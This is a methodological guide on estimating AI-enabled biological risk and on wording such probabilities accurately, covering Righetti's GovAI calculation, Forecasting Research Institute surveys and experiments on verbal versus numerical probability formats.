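The imagined trial would measure only the change from 1% to 11%, which on its own produces about a third of the total increase. The rest comes from Righetti's judgement that AI good enough to help graduates would also help everyone else, and that easier attacks would attract more attackers. Both assumptions are plausible, but the trial would not test them, so it would be wrong to write that such a result "would mean" a 1% annual risk.

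### Recover the deaths per epidemic

Readers can work out the deaths per epidemic implied by a claim by dividing the extra deaths per year by the increase in annual probability. If the probability rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, an increase of 0.85 percentage points, then 12,000 extra deaths a year implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 / 0.0085). Readers can judge whether 1.4 million is reasonable much more easily than they can judge 12,000 a year.

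The division also reveals a mismatch, because Righetti lists the deaths per epidemic as 2.5 million. Multiplying that by 0.85% gives about 21,000 extra deaths a year, well above 12,000. The most likely explanation is that 2.5 million is a mean, pulled upwards by a few enormous epidemics, while the yearly totals (2,000 deaths without the AI and 14,000 with it) are medians of the simulation results. Expected harm is by definition a mean. The published range for the baseline is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the lopsided curve that analysts usually assume for such quantities, the baseline mean would be about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year rather than 2,000.

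Redoing the calculation also reveals smaller slips. Righetti's tables label the row for practical obstacles "caught or otherwise stopped", but the calculation works only if the figures are the shares who get through. For people without a biology PhD, that share is 26% in the main tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. All three are within the stated range of 10% to 70%, but in the AI scenario, using 50% instead of 26% nearly doubles the annual probability, from 1.1% to 2.0%.

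### How far one input moves the answer

The Active Site trial bears most directly on the 1% laboratory success rate for science graduates. Multiplying that rate by the trial's later estimate for the core tasks (1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35), with everything else unchanged, raises the annual probability from 0.16% to 0.17%, with a range of 0.15% to 0.20%. Even a true doubling of graduates' success would raise it only to 0.19%. The effect is small because biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the baseline risk.

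This illustrates the method and shouldn't be published as an estimate. The Active Site trial differs on every point from Righetti's imagined study, in which participants have degrees, three months and $100,000 to make a whole virus, and the comparison group has AI models from 2023.

Changing two inputs together can raise expected harm by more than the sum of their separate effects. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the number who try rises from 0.03 to 1 per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year, because the extra attackers are also more capable.

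The number of people who try is also the input with the weakest evidence. Righetti's estimate of 0.03 per million, with a stated range of 0.003 to 0.3, lies between a rate based on about two comparable cases in thirty years (0.01) and one based on plots against US presidents (0.1). Public records may miss plots that failed early. For one toxin, they show about 0.3 US incidents a year, while some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions was above ten. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* illustrates the doubt by asking whether a typical American mass shooter, with no special expertise, would choose a bioweapon over bullets.

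The damage term can change the total just as much. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, the low end of Righetti's range, the extra 0.85 percentage points would mean 850 more expected deaths a year. At the high end, 10 million, the increase would be 85,000. Righetti also considers AI that helps find a more dangerous virus, which is closer to the worry about biological design tools. In that case, the annual probability rises only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mostly because each epidemic is deadlier.

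With all the inputs varying together, the 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline probability and 0.15% to 13% for the AI scenario. Most of the uncertainty is about inputs that both estimates share, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean AI might make no difference. For example, if ten times as many people would try as Righetti supposed, both probabilities go up about tenfold, and so does the gap between them.

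Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the calculation and supplied their own figures. Their median probabilities were 0.1% for the baseline and 0.6% for the AI scenario. They had read Righetti's draft and reasoning before answering, so their figures support the calculation less than independent estimates would. Even so, some of them gave ranges for the same input that didn't overlap.

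### Asking forecasters for the answer directly

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies predictions, skips most of the chain and asks people for the final probability. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey, taken before the Active Site results were in, in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

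| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people overestimated the novices and greatly overestimated the AI. The superforecasters came closest, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The institute then asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. This event is broader than Righetti's because it includes accidents as well as attacks, and it is also larger. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, those two probabilities correspond to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths in the year. "Forecasters put the risk at 0.3%"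 is true but omits a disagreement of at least two-hundredfold between the top and bottom quarters.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A journalist could report that forecasters had cut the risk by a third, even though 39 of the 65 hadn't lowered their forecasts. Their reluctance makes sense if novices in laboratories are only a small part of the risk, as they are in Righetti's baseline. The spread of answers also narrowed, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some may just have moved closer to the others' answers.

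The survey also asked people to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. In that scenario, the median outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the risk. In Righetti's baseline, a fivefold rise in graduates' laboratory success raises the annual probability from 0.16% to 0.29%. In both cases the risk grows by much less than the uplift, because most of it comes from people and events that the uplift doesn't affect. A headline that turned "five times as successful" into "five times the danger" would be wrong on either calculation.

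### A condition that came true early

The most often quoted figures come from an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

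Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The 1.5% was the participants' estimate for a world in which AI passed the test, and they were probably picturing one several years away with other changes too, so it isn't their estimate of the risk now. The institute surveyed 77 people after o3 had passed, and the median was again 0.3%. The participants and the exact question differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, a writer who quotes the 1.5% should give its condition and date, and say that a later survey didn't show the same rise.

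These experts expected models to take longer than they did to reach a given level of performance on a test, while the later group overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. A simple correction, such as assuming that experts always underrate AI, therefore won't work. General track records don't help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared 169 people on 38 questions with known answers and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. The institute acknowledges in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that it is still unknown whether people who do well on near-term questions also do well five to eight years ahead. Forecasts of an event with a 0.3% annual probability are even harder to check.

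A communicator should not present Righetti's 0.15% and the surveys' 0.3% as independent estimates whose similarity confirms both. Righetti co-wrote the earlier survey and used its answers to set several of the calculation's inputs, and the five superforecasters who reviewed the calculation had taken part in that survey.

### Median or mean

Suppose five forecasters give these probabilities for an outbreak next year that would kill 100,000 people. The numbers are invented.

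| Forecaster | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.01% | 10 |
| Ben | 0.1% | 100 |
| Chloe | 0.3% | 300 |
| Dev | 1% | 1,000 |
| Eva | 10% | 10,000 |

The median forecast, Chloe's 0.3%, gives 300 expected deaths. The mean forecast, 2.28%, gives 2,280. If each of the five forecasts is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability to use. The median can then badly understate expected harm, because it would be 0.3% whether Eva had said 1% or 90%.

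However, Eva's forecast accounts for almost nine tenths of the mean. Without it, the mean falls to 0.35%, close to the median. If she knows something the others don't, leaving her forecast out discards the most important one in the set. But most of the mean comes from an error if she misread the question. Righetti found that some forecasts of how many people would attempt an attack were so high that the forecasters had probably misunderstood the survey question.

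It is best to report the median, quartiles and mean, and to say how much the mean changes without the highest answer. It also helps to read the reasons given by the person who gave that answer. If only the median and quartiles are available, they can still be used to calculate a minimum for the mean. In the survey of 77 people, a quarter answered 1% or more and another quarter answered between 0.3% and 1%, so the mean was at least about 0.33%. A few very high answers could have made it much higher.

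### Objections to the arithmetic

Critics say that multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. If six inputs are each three times too high, the answer is 729 times too high. Errors can partly cancel if some inputs are too high and others too low, but they may all be off in the same direction. One of Righetti's reviewers complained that the process would "compound any errors in estimation" and that it was easy to lose track of one's own view.

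Long chains can also make a risk look too small. People tend to estimate each step for an average person, forgetting that anyone who has completed the earlier steps is probably unusually able or determined. Forecasters call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The Active Site trial is a small example, since more of the AI group completed all three tasks than the separate success rates would suggest. Righetti tried to correct for this by raising the estimated share of capable people who would get past the practical obstacles, and by asking reviewers for an overall judgement as well as the inputs. Several reviewers adjusted the product of the inputs, but most found it a fair approximation of what they believed.

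The best reply to the critics is that anyone who judges the risk is already making these guesses, whether or not they multiply them. Someone who calls the risk negligible must believe that very few people would try, that nearly all would fail, or that outbreaks would stay small. Writing the chain down shows which of these they believe, and two people who disagree about the total may find that they disagree about only one input. The total is still imprecise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same four factors for AI-assisted cyberattacks and advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) keeps the chain but rates changes in attempts, success and severity in words instead of numbers, with a separate rating for confidence. In public material, it is usually safer to report which input matters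 most, and roughly how much, than to report the total.

Another objection is that a chain covers only the paths someone thought to include. Righetti leaves out states, larger groups, accidents and agents that don't spread from person to person, and so suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI. That is fair as long as readers don't assume the figure for lone attackers is itself cautious, since it could easily be too high. The paths can also change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that automated laboratories and similar tools may turn physical obstacles into information problems, which AI can do more to help solve. If so, a chain model from 2025 may have the wrong steps as well as the wrong numbers.

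Defences can improve too, and Righetti's AI scenario deliberately assumes no new ones. In the institute's earlier survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Quoting only the 1.25% overstates the risk the experts expected with these safeguards, but the 0.4% applies only if companies and governments adopt them and they work. Giving both figures also shows how much the experts thought the safeguards would reduce the annual risk (0.85 percentage points).

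### State the baseline, the change and the conditions

Writers could describe Righetti's result as "AI could make a bioterrorist epidemic seven times as likely" or as "AI could add less than one percentage point to the annual risk of a bioterrorist epidemic." The first sounds alarming and the second trivial because each leaves out the baseline. Giving both probabilities, 0.15% and 1.0%, lets readers work out either version.

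A statement of expected harm also needs to specify the period it covers. A risk of 1.0% a year comes to almost 10% over ten years if the annual risk stays the same, so a reader who mistakes one for the other is wrong by a factor of almost ten. The statement needs to describe the baseline too, since "without AI", "with the AI of 2023" and "with today's AI" are three different starting points.

To save space, writers most often cut the conditions attached to an estimate. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey on AI risk in general, found that the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress was slow, and 5% if it was rapid. Without the condition, either number could be reported as "what experts think".

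A sentence with all the necessary parts looks like this:

*Who* estimated in *year* that the chance of *event* in *period* would go from *baseline* to *new figure* if *conditions*.

Filled in for the GovAI calculation, it reads:

Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated in 2025 that the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths would rise from about 0.15% to about 1.0% if future AI substantially helped science graduates with both laboratory work and planning, and nobody added new safeguards.

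## Choose words, numbers and ranges

The Forecasting Research Institute's 77 forecasters raised their median estimate of the probability of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7% when they imagined a trial that showed fivefold uplift. A writer could accurately say that the risk stays "very unlikely", more than doubles, or rises by less than half a percentage point, but each version would give readers a very different idea of the danger. Psychologists and economists have tested many such choices, but with forecasts about climate, war and money rather than AI and biology, and mostly with probabilities far above 1%.

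### What readers hear in a word

Forecasters tend to prefer expressing probabilities in words, while their audiences tend to prefer numbers. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) cites an analysis of US National Weather Service tweets in which 99.9% of the forecasts that expressed a probability did so in words. Words take less effort to produce than numbers, and "likely" is harder to prove wrong than "75%".

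According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare, so a "possible" rain shower sounds more probable than a "possible" pandemic.

"Unlikely" has the same problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and NATO each publish a scheme that ties such words to numbers, but the two schemes use different numbers. Readers also interpreted such words differently from one another in two sets of experiments, reported in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) and *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025).

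| Who defines or reads "unlikely" | Meaning |
|---|---|
| IPCC scheme | 0% to 33% |
| NATO scheme | 10% to 40% |
| 74 and 242 UK readers (Juanchich and colleagues) | 19% and 24% on average |
| 141 US and Canadian readers (Collins and Mandel) | 48% on average |

The 48% may come from people choosing the middle of the scale to say "I don't know". It probably doesn't mean that North Americans think an unlikely event happens half the time. Mandel and Irwin recruited from the same online panel company as Collins and Mandel, and when they gave people only a word, 37% answered with a figure between 49% and 51%. Many of these people may have had no number in mind. If so, a fair share of readers don't turn the word into a probability.

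Verbal probability scales have a more basic problem in AI and biology, because the probabilities in dispute are so small that they fall into a single category. The IPCC's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1%, and NATO's "highly unlikely" covers everything below 10%. A writer who uses only these phrases can't show a rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, or even Righetti's nearly sevenfold rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

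### Words, numbers or both

Mandel and Irwin's experiment had 1,202 participants from the United States and Canada. Everyone first saw NATO's list of five phrases and then read an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. The report gave the chance that half of them would survive (or die) as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as a word with its range ("likely (namely, there is a 60% - 90% chance)"), or as the range alone. Participants then gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability the analyst had in mind.

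| | Word | Word and range | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates inside the intended range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Average share of the reader's own range that lay inside the intended one | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Answers between 49% and 51% | 37% | 9% | 6% |

Among people who saw only a word, the median reading was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Adding the range removed most of this confusion, and the word had no measurable effect when the range was present.

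The experiment also suggests that a glossary is a poor substitute for putting the number in the sentence. Participants could reopen NATO's list of definitions before answering, and about half did. Doing so helped those who had been given only a word, but they still did worse than people who had the numbers in the sentence. Some of the word-only group had seen a version of the list with no numbers, and their best estimates were about as good as those of people who had seen the full list.

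About three in ten people gave a best estimate outside the stated numerical range, even though it was still on the screen. Roughly one in five participants also gave a best estimate outside their own lowest and highest figures. Some of the errors must therefore come from haste or confusion, which changing the format won't fix.

Earlier experiments on the IPCC's wording suggest the same. In one by Budescu and colleagues, which Mandel and Irwin summarise, people read sentences from IPCC reports with no guidance, with access to the panel's table of meanings, or with numbers beside each probability phrase. Those who saw the numbers beside the phrases came closest to the meanings the panel intended. Later studies found the same advantage with participants from 24 countries and 17 languages, and with the phrases that US intelligence agencies use. However, none of these studies tested numbers alone,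 so they couldn't show whether including the phrases made any difference.

A medical study suggests that adding a word to a numerical probability can make people's estimates of a risk less accurate. Knapp and colleagues, also summarised by Mandel and Irwin, described the risks of a cancer treatment to one group as "up to 1 in 10" and to another as "common" together with "up to 1 in 10". Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that also read "common" did so by much more, probably because they relied partly on the word's everyday meaning instead of the number. "Very unlikely (0.3%)" could have the opposite effect, leading readers to dismiss a figure that might deserve attention when the outcome is an epidemic.

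People may also act differently on a probability when it is given in words, even if they have understood it correctly. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) offered 200 people in the UK lottery tickets, each with a possible £2 prize. Half the design used IPCC phrases for the chance of winning and half used percentages. Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. For medium and high chances, they set significantly lower prices when the chance was given in words, even when they had translated the words into the intended numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to a dislike of ambiguity.

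The effect was not found for low probabilities, so it is little help in predicting how people react to "a 0.3% chance of an outbreak". It matters more for claims about safeguards, which usually involve high probabilities. Readers may value a screening system less when told it is "likely" to stop a dangerous order than when told it has a 75% chance of doing so.

Quality Digest describes 21 experiments from the Wharton business school in which people comparing options gave more weight to numbers than to information in words or charts. So if a document gives the probability of an outbreak as "0.3%" and the damage as "severe", readers may compare risks on probability alone. It is better to give both as numbers, or at least to put the number of deaths in the same sentence as the probability.

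When the only estimate of a risk is an expert's "unlikely", the writer shouldn't invent a percentage. The expert can usually give a percentage or a range if asked. If the expert can't, the writer should quote the word and name the expert, because nobody else knows what the expert meant by it.

### "Unlikely" turns attention away from the event

Phrases that express the same probability can make people think about opposite outcomes. "There is a small chance of a flood" makes people think of reasons why it might flood, whereas "a flood is unlikely" makes them think of reasons why it won't. Juanchich and colleagues studied the consequences of this difference in eight experiments on climate forecasts, with 4,150 people.

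In one study, 481 UK residents saw a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise. They then completed a sentence by choosing an amount of rise that was "unlikely" or one for which there was "a small possibility". Participants interpreted the two phrases as similar probabilities (24% and 19%). Yet 60% of those given "unlikely" chose an amount that no model had predicted, compared with 11% of those given "a small possibility". Misreading the graph doesn't explain this, because most participants could read it correctly, and those who could were just as likely to choose an amount that no model had predicted.

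Many readers take "unlikely" to describe something outside the range of possible outcomes. If an analysis finds that a large AI-assisted epidemic is possible but has a low probability, calling it "unlikely" may suggest that the analysis found no way for it to happen.

The word also made scientists seem to disagree. In another experiment, 802 people each read one of four forecasts about global warming of 3°C, all attributed to the IPCC, and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

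| Wording of the forecast | Average number said to agree |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3°C | 40 |

"Unlikely" may sound like dissent because people often use it to contradict someone in an argument. Rewording the sentence as "likely… not" did no better, as the last row shows. Another option is "the likelihood is low", which has no negative prefix. In an experiment with 301 people, 35% of those who read this phrase thought that the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 53% for "unlikely" and 26% for "a small probability". Even so, 86% of readers explained the phrase by giving a reason why the event would not happen.

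The effect on perceived agreement was large (1.17 standard deviations) for newspaper headlines about rising temperatures in Australia but small (0.21) for headlines about falling rainfall in Africa. It disappeared for a temperature forecast that went beyond what participants already expected. Wording did not affect how worried people were in the experiment with the four forecasts, but it did in a later one. Many readers will find an AI-assisted epidemic more extreme than anything they expect, so the effect on perceived agreement may be weaker for this subject than for climate.

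Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases such as "a small probability" for outcomes that the evidence supports. That advice needs adjusting for AI and biology, because their readers took "a small probability" to mean about 15%, which is fifty times a risk of 0.3%. Writing "a 0.3% chance" still presents the event as something that could happen, without exaggerating how likely it is.

Dropping "unlikely" also makes experts seem to agree more. For climate change, that corrects a mistake, because scientists do largely agree about warming. But among the institute's forecasters, the top quarter's estimates were at least 200 times the bottom quarter's. A writer who drops "unlikely" when reporting their forecasts therefore has to state the disagreement in a separate sentence to avoid giving a false impression of consensus.

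"Unlikely" remains a good word for a claim that lacks support and that readers can safely set aside.

Readers can also take a verbal probability as unintended advice. Collins and Mandel had 601 people read a financial adviser's forecast that a share was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or had "about a 25% chance" of doing so (other groups read "likely" or "about a 75% chance"). Readers of "unlikely" said that it conveyed a recommendation about investing more clearly than it conveyed a probability. Readers of "25%" said the opposite, and both differences were moderate, at just under half a standard deviation. A policymaker may therefore read "an attack of this kind is unlikely" as "you needn't act". Writers who mean that should say so in a separate sentence and give their reasons.

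### Words suit people who want to persuade

Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, tested whether experts choose words because words are easier to slant. In their first experiment, 500 people in the United States knew the exact chance of drawing a red ball from a box and had to describe it to 500 others, who guessed the chance from the message. Some senders earned more if the guess was accurate, some if it was high, and some if it was low. Senders paid for accuracy chose words over numbers 14% of the time. Paying senders to persuade raised that share by 25 percentage points.

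In the second experiment, academic researchers told government policymakers how large an effect a research paper had found. Researchers with a reason to be accurate chose words over numbers 13% of the time, and a reason to make the effect look large raised that by 29 percentage points. Three quarters gave a figure no more than 10% above the true one, even when they had a reason to exaggerate. But those who preferred words chose phrases that exaggerated the effect by a further 64%, judging by what other people took those phrases to mean.

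The policymakers were misled, and their estimates were 22% higher when the researcher had a reason to exaggerate. Both the 64% and the 22% only just reached statistical significance, so their exact size is doubtful. In the red-ball experiment, receivers who were told about the sender's payment still did not discount the message enough. Naming a speaker's interests is still right, but readers also need the number.

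These experiments are relevant to both sides of the argument about AI. A campaigner can write that a model gives novices "substantial" help, and a company can describe the same result as "limited" help. Senders in the experiments were also more likely to switch to words when the truth was inconvenient for them. An editor can check whether a draft gives numbers where they support the case and adjectives where they don't. A University of Warwick summary suggests that future research explore combining language with numerical benchmarks.

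### Percentages and "1 in N"

The largest difference between formats comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes. The institute asked 912 US college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and later asked people from the same sample again in a different format.

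| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in N" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The answers differ by a factor of 750,000 in the first pair and 600,000 in the second. People's opinions about the end of the world don't change that much between two questionnaires, so at least one form of the question did not measure a settled belief.

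The 750,000-fold difference in answers can't be attributed to the "1 in N" format alone. The second questionnaire also gave people ten examples for comparison, which may have lowered their answers. These included a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president. The percentage format can also raise answers, because most people answer in whole numbers and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%. To separate these effects, researchers would need to give some people the same examples in percentages, and others the "1 in N" format with either more ordinary examples or none.

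The survey also measured what people wrote down, whereas a communicator wants to know what people understand when they read. Its findings apply most clearly to quoting polls, where a statement such as "The public puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2%" reflects the questionnaire as much as the public's views. The same caution applies to asking an audience for its estimates before a debate. Experts and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, so their estimates may be steadier, but their median estimates for extinction caused by AI (3% and 0.38%) were not tested in the same way.

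Small percentages are easy to misread by a decimal place, and few people have a feel for the difference between 0.05% and 0.005%. "1 in 20,000" is easier to picture than "0.005%", but risks in the "1 in N" form are harder to compare because N goes down as the risk goes up. A reader has to stop and think about whether 1 in 143 is a higher or lower risk than 1 in 333.

A fixed denominator, as in "from 3 in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000", keeps the larger number with the larger risk and needs no decimals. For a medicine, the 1,000 would be patients, but an outbreak in a particular year has no such group, so "3 chances in 1,000" is more accurate. "Once every 333 years" is more likely to mislead, because readers may take it to mean that nothing will happen for centuries.

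### Relative and absolute change

When a risk rises from 0.3% to 0.7%, the relative change is the ratio of the two probabilities (2.3 times as high) and the absolute change is the difference between them (0.4 percentage points). The same ratio can describe very different situations. The first and last rows of this table are invented, and both are for an outbreak that kills 100,000 people.

| Change in annual probability | Ratio | Difference | Extra expected deaths a year |
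|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003% to 0.0007% | 2.3 | 0.0004 points | 0.4 |
| 0.3% to 0.7% | 2.3 | 0.4 points | 400 |
| 30% to 70% | 2.3 | 40 points | 40,000 |

The statement "the risk more than doubles" is true of all three rows. A reader who sees only that statement has to guess the baseline, and someone who has just read several alarming articles may guess a high one.

Expected harm depends on the difference, which is a good reason to always give it. The ratio still matters for some decisions. If AI caused the whole rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, it would account for more than half of the 0.7% risk, and an official deciding where to spend a safety budget would want to know that. The difference alone doesn't show this, because "0.4 points" could also describe a rise from 50% to 50.4%, where AI would be a minor contributor. Giving both probabilities, as in the sentence about Righetti's estimate, lets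 readers work out both the difference and the ratio.

Readers can misunderstand a change in risk even when the numbers are right. "The risk rises by 0.4%" could mean that 0.3% becomes 0.7% or that it becomes 0.3012%, so the phrase "percentage points" is necessary. Parry and colleagues call the rise from 0.3% to 0.7% a two-fold increase, which rounds 2.3 down and which some readers take to mean that the risk has tripled. "2.3 times as high" is clearer because it has only one meaning.

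In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert estimated a risk of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. A writer could correctly call the second figure five times as high as the first, 400% higher, or 1.2 percentage points higher. "400% higher" contains the largest number and is the easiest to misread, because people confuse it with "four times as high".

### Lives saved and lives lost

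The risk of harm can also be stated as the chance that the harm won't happen. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, half the participants read about the chance that 500 of the 1,000 civilians would survive, and the others about the chance that 500 would die. This framing made no detectable difference to the probabilities they gave, whether these came in words, numbers or both. Earlier studies found that people distinguish better between high and low probability words when the outcome is good, so this single result doesn't settle whether framing has an effect.

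It also covers only what people thought the analyst meant, and the wording can still change their decisions. Juanchich and colleagues point to the well-known finding that people choose differently when they read "a 20% chance of success" than when they read "an 80% chance of failure".

The positive version also makes large changes in very small risks look minor. If the chance of avoiding an outbreak falls from 99.7% to 99.3%, the risk more than doubles, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The change looks like nothing because readers naturally compare the 0.4-point difference with 99 and not with 0.3. Safeguards have the same problem. If a screening system improves from stopping 90% of dangerous orders to stopping 95%, the improvement sounds slight, but it halves the number that get through, from 10 in 100 to 5 in 100.

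For this reason, it is usually best to state the probability of the event the audience is deciding about, which is normally the harm. To describe how well a safeguard works, a writer can give its success and failure rates in one sentence: "It stops 95 in 100 dangerous orders and misses 5."

### Single figures, ranges and their ends

A single figure is easy to remember but hides the uncertainty. A range shows it, and the experiments suggest that readers handle ranges reasonably well. Mandel and Irwin's participants understood "60% - 90%" far better than "likely". In the climate experiment, "10–33%" focused readers' attention on the event and produced the highest perceived agreement of the four wordings.

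However, some readers don't take the middle of a range as the best estimate. In Mandel and Irwin's range-only group, the average best estimate was 15 points from the midpoint, as far away as either end of the range, partly because some people answered outside it. Giving only the upper end is also risky. In the Knapp study, people overestimated the danger after reading "up to 1 in 10", even without the word "common". "Up to" gives only the worst case, so readers have to guess how far below it the truth usually lies.

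The width of a range can also affect people's decisions. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research in which people offered less for a bet as the range of possible probabilities widened, even though the average probability stayed the same. That research was about winning money, so it doesn't show whether a wide range makes people more or less worried about an epidemic.

Using the midpoint of a range can be a serious mistake when probabilities are small, because the ranges are lopsided. The midpoints here come from ranges in Righetti's calculation and the institute's survey.

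| Estimate | Range | Central figure | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, before the new AI | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| Righetti, with the new AI | 0.15% to 13% | 1.0% | 6.6% |
| Survey of 77 forecasters | 0.005% to 1% | 0.3% | 0.50% |

A reader who sees only "between 0.15% and 13%" and takes the midpoint will believe the risk is more than six times as high as Righetti's central estimate. Quoting only one end of the range can also mislead. "The risk could be as high as 13%" and "the risk could be as low as 0.15%" are both true, but they give very different impressions of the same estimate.

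A dishonest writer can also use a range to mislead. Thaler and colleagues let another group of senders choose between an exact number and an interval ten percentage points wide. Paying them to persuade made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the interval. If the true chance is 57%, "60%" is a lie, while "between 55% and 65%" is defensible but still nudges the reader's estimate upwards. The senders knew the exact probability and didn't need an interval. Nobody knows the exact probability of AI-enabled biological risks, so leaving out the range would be worse. Writers can guard against misuse by giving the source's central figure first, then its published range, unaltered.

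Readers also need to know what a range covers. Righetti's range covers 90% of simulation results, but the survey's covers only the middle half of forecasters, so it looks narrower than it would if it also covered 90%. A writer can give the survey's result in full in one line, as "0.3%, with the middle half of forecasters between 0.005% and 1%."

### One estimate in six versions

Each of these sentences describes the rise in the forecasters' median from 0.3% to 0.7%. "Major outbreak" means the human-caused outbreak in 2028 that the survey asked about.

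| Version | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The chance of a major outbreak would more than double. | Overstates | There is no baseline, and most readers will imagine one well above 0.3%. |
| 2. The chance of a major outbreak would rise by 0.4 percentage points. | Understates | It hides the doubling, and 0.4 looks negligible to anyone who isn't thinking about 100,000 deaths. |
| 3. A major outbreak would remain very unlikely. | Understates | The change has disappeared, and the wording invites reasons why an outbreak won't happen. |
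| 4. The chance of avoiding a major outbreak would fall from 99.7% to 99.3%. | Understates | Both probabilities are there, but the change looks tiny beside 99%. |
| 5. The chance of a major outbreak would rise from 1 in 333 to 1 in 143. | Fair but hard to read | The numbers fall as the risk rises, and "333" looks more exact than a rounded forecast can be. |
| 6. The chance of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, or from 3 to 7 chances in 1,000. | Fair on size, overstates certainty | Readers can work out the ratio and the difference, but they see no sign of how far the forecasters disagreed. |

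Experimental evidence directly supports the verdict on version 3, although it comes from climate forecasts with higher probabilities. The verdicts on versions 1, 2 and 4 are based mainly on what each sentence leaves out, and a particular audience might react differently. An actuary, for instance, would probably ask for the baseline before worrying about version 1.

All six also omit the condition, which no choice of format can replace. Version 6 becomes safe to publish with two more pieces of information:

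Forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded at key laboratory tasks with AI and 5% without it. Opinions varied widely. For the 0.3% figure, a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more.

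## State the strength of the evidence and the disagreement

The forecasters had almost no cases to count when they estimated a 0.3% chance of a major outbreak in 2028. Readers can't tell that from the number, because a surgeon's 0.3% complication rate, counted over ten thousand operations, looks the same.

### Label the evidence as well as the estimate

Many panels that write medical treatment guidelines use a standard system called GRADE, which rates the evidence for an effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. The panel then lowers the rating for problems such as a biased design, conflicting results, a wide confidence interval, or participants who differ from the patients the guideline covers. The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding by the amount of evidence and how well it agrees, and gives probabilities on a separate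 scale.

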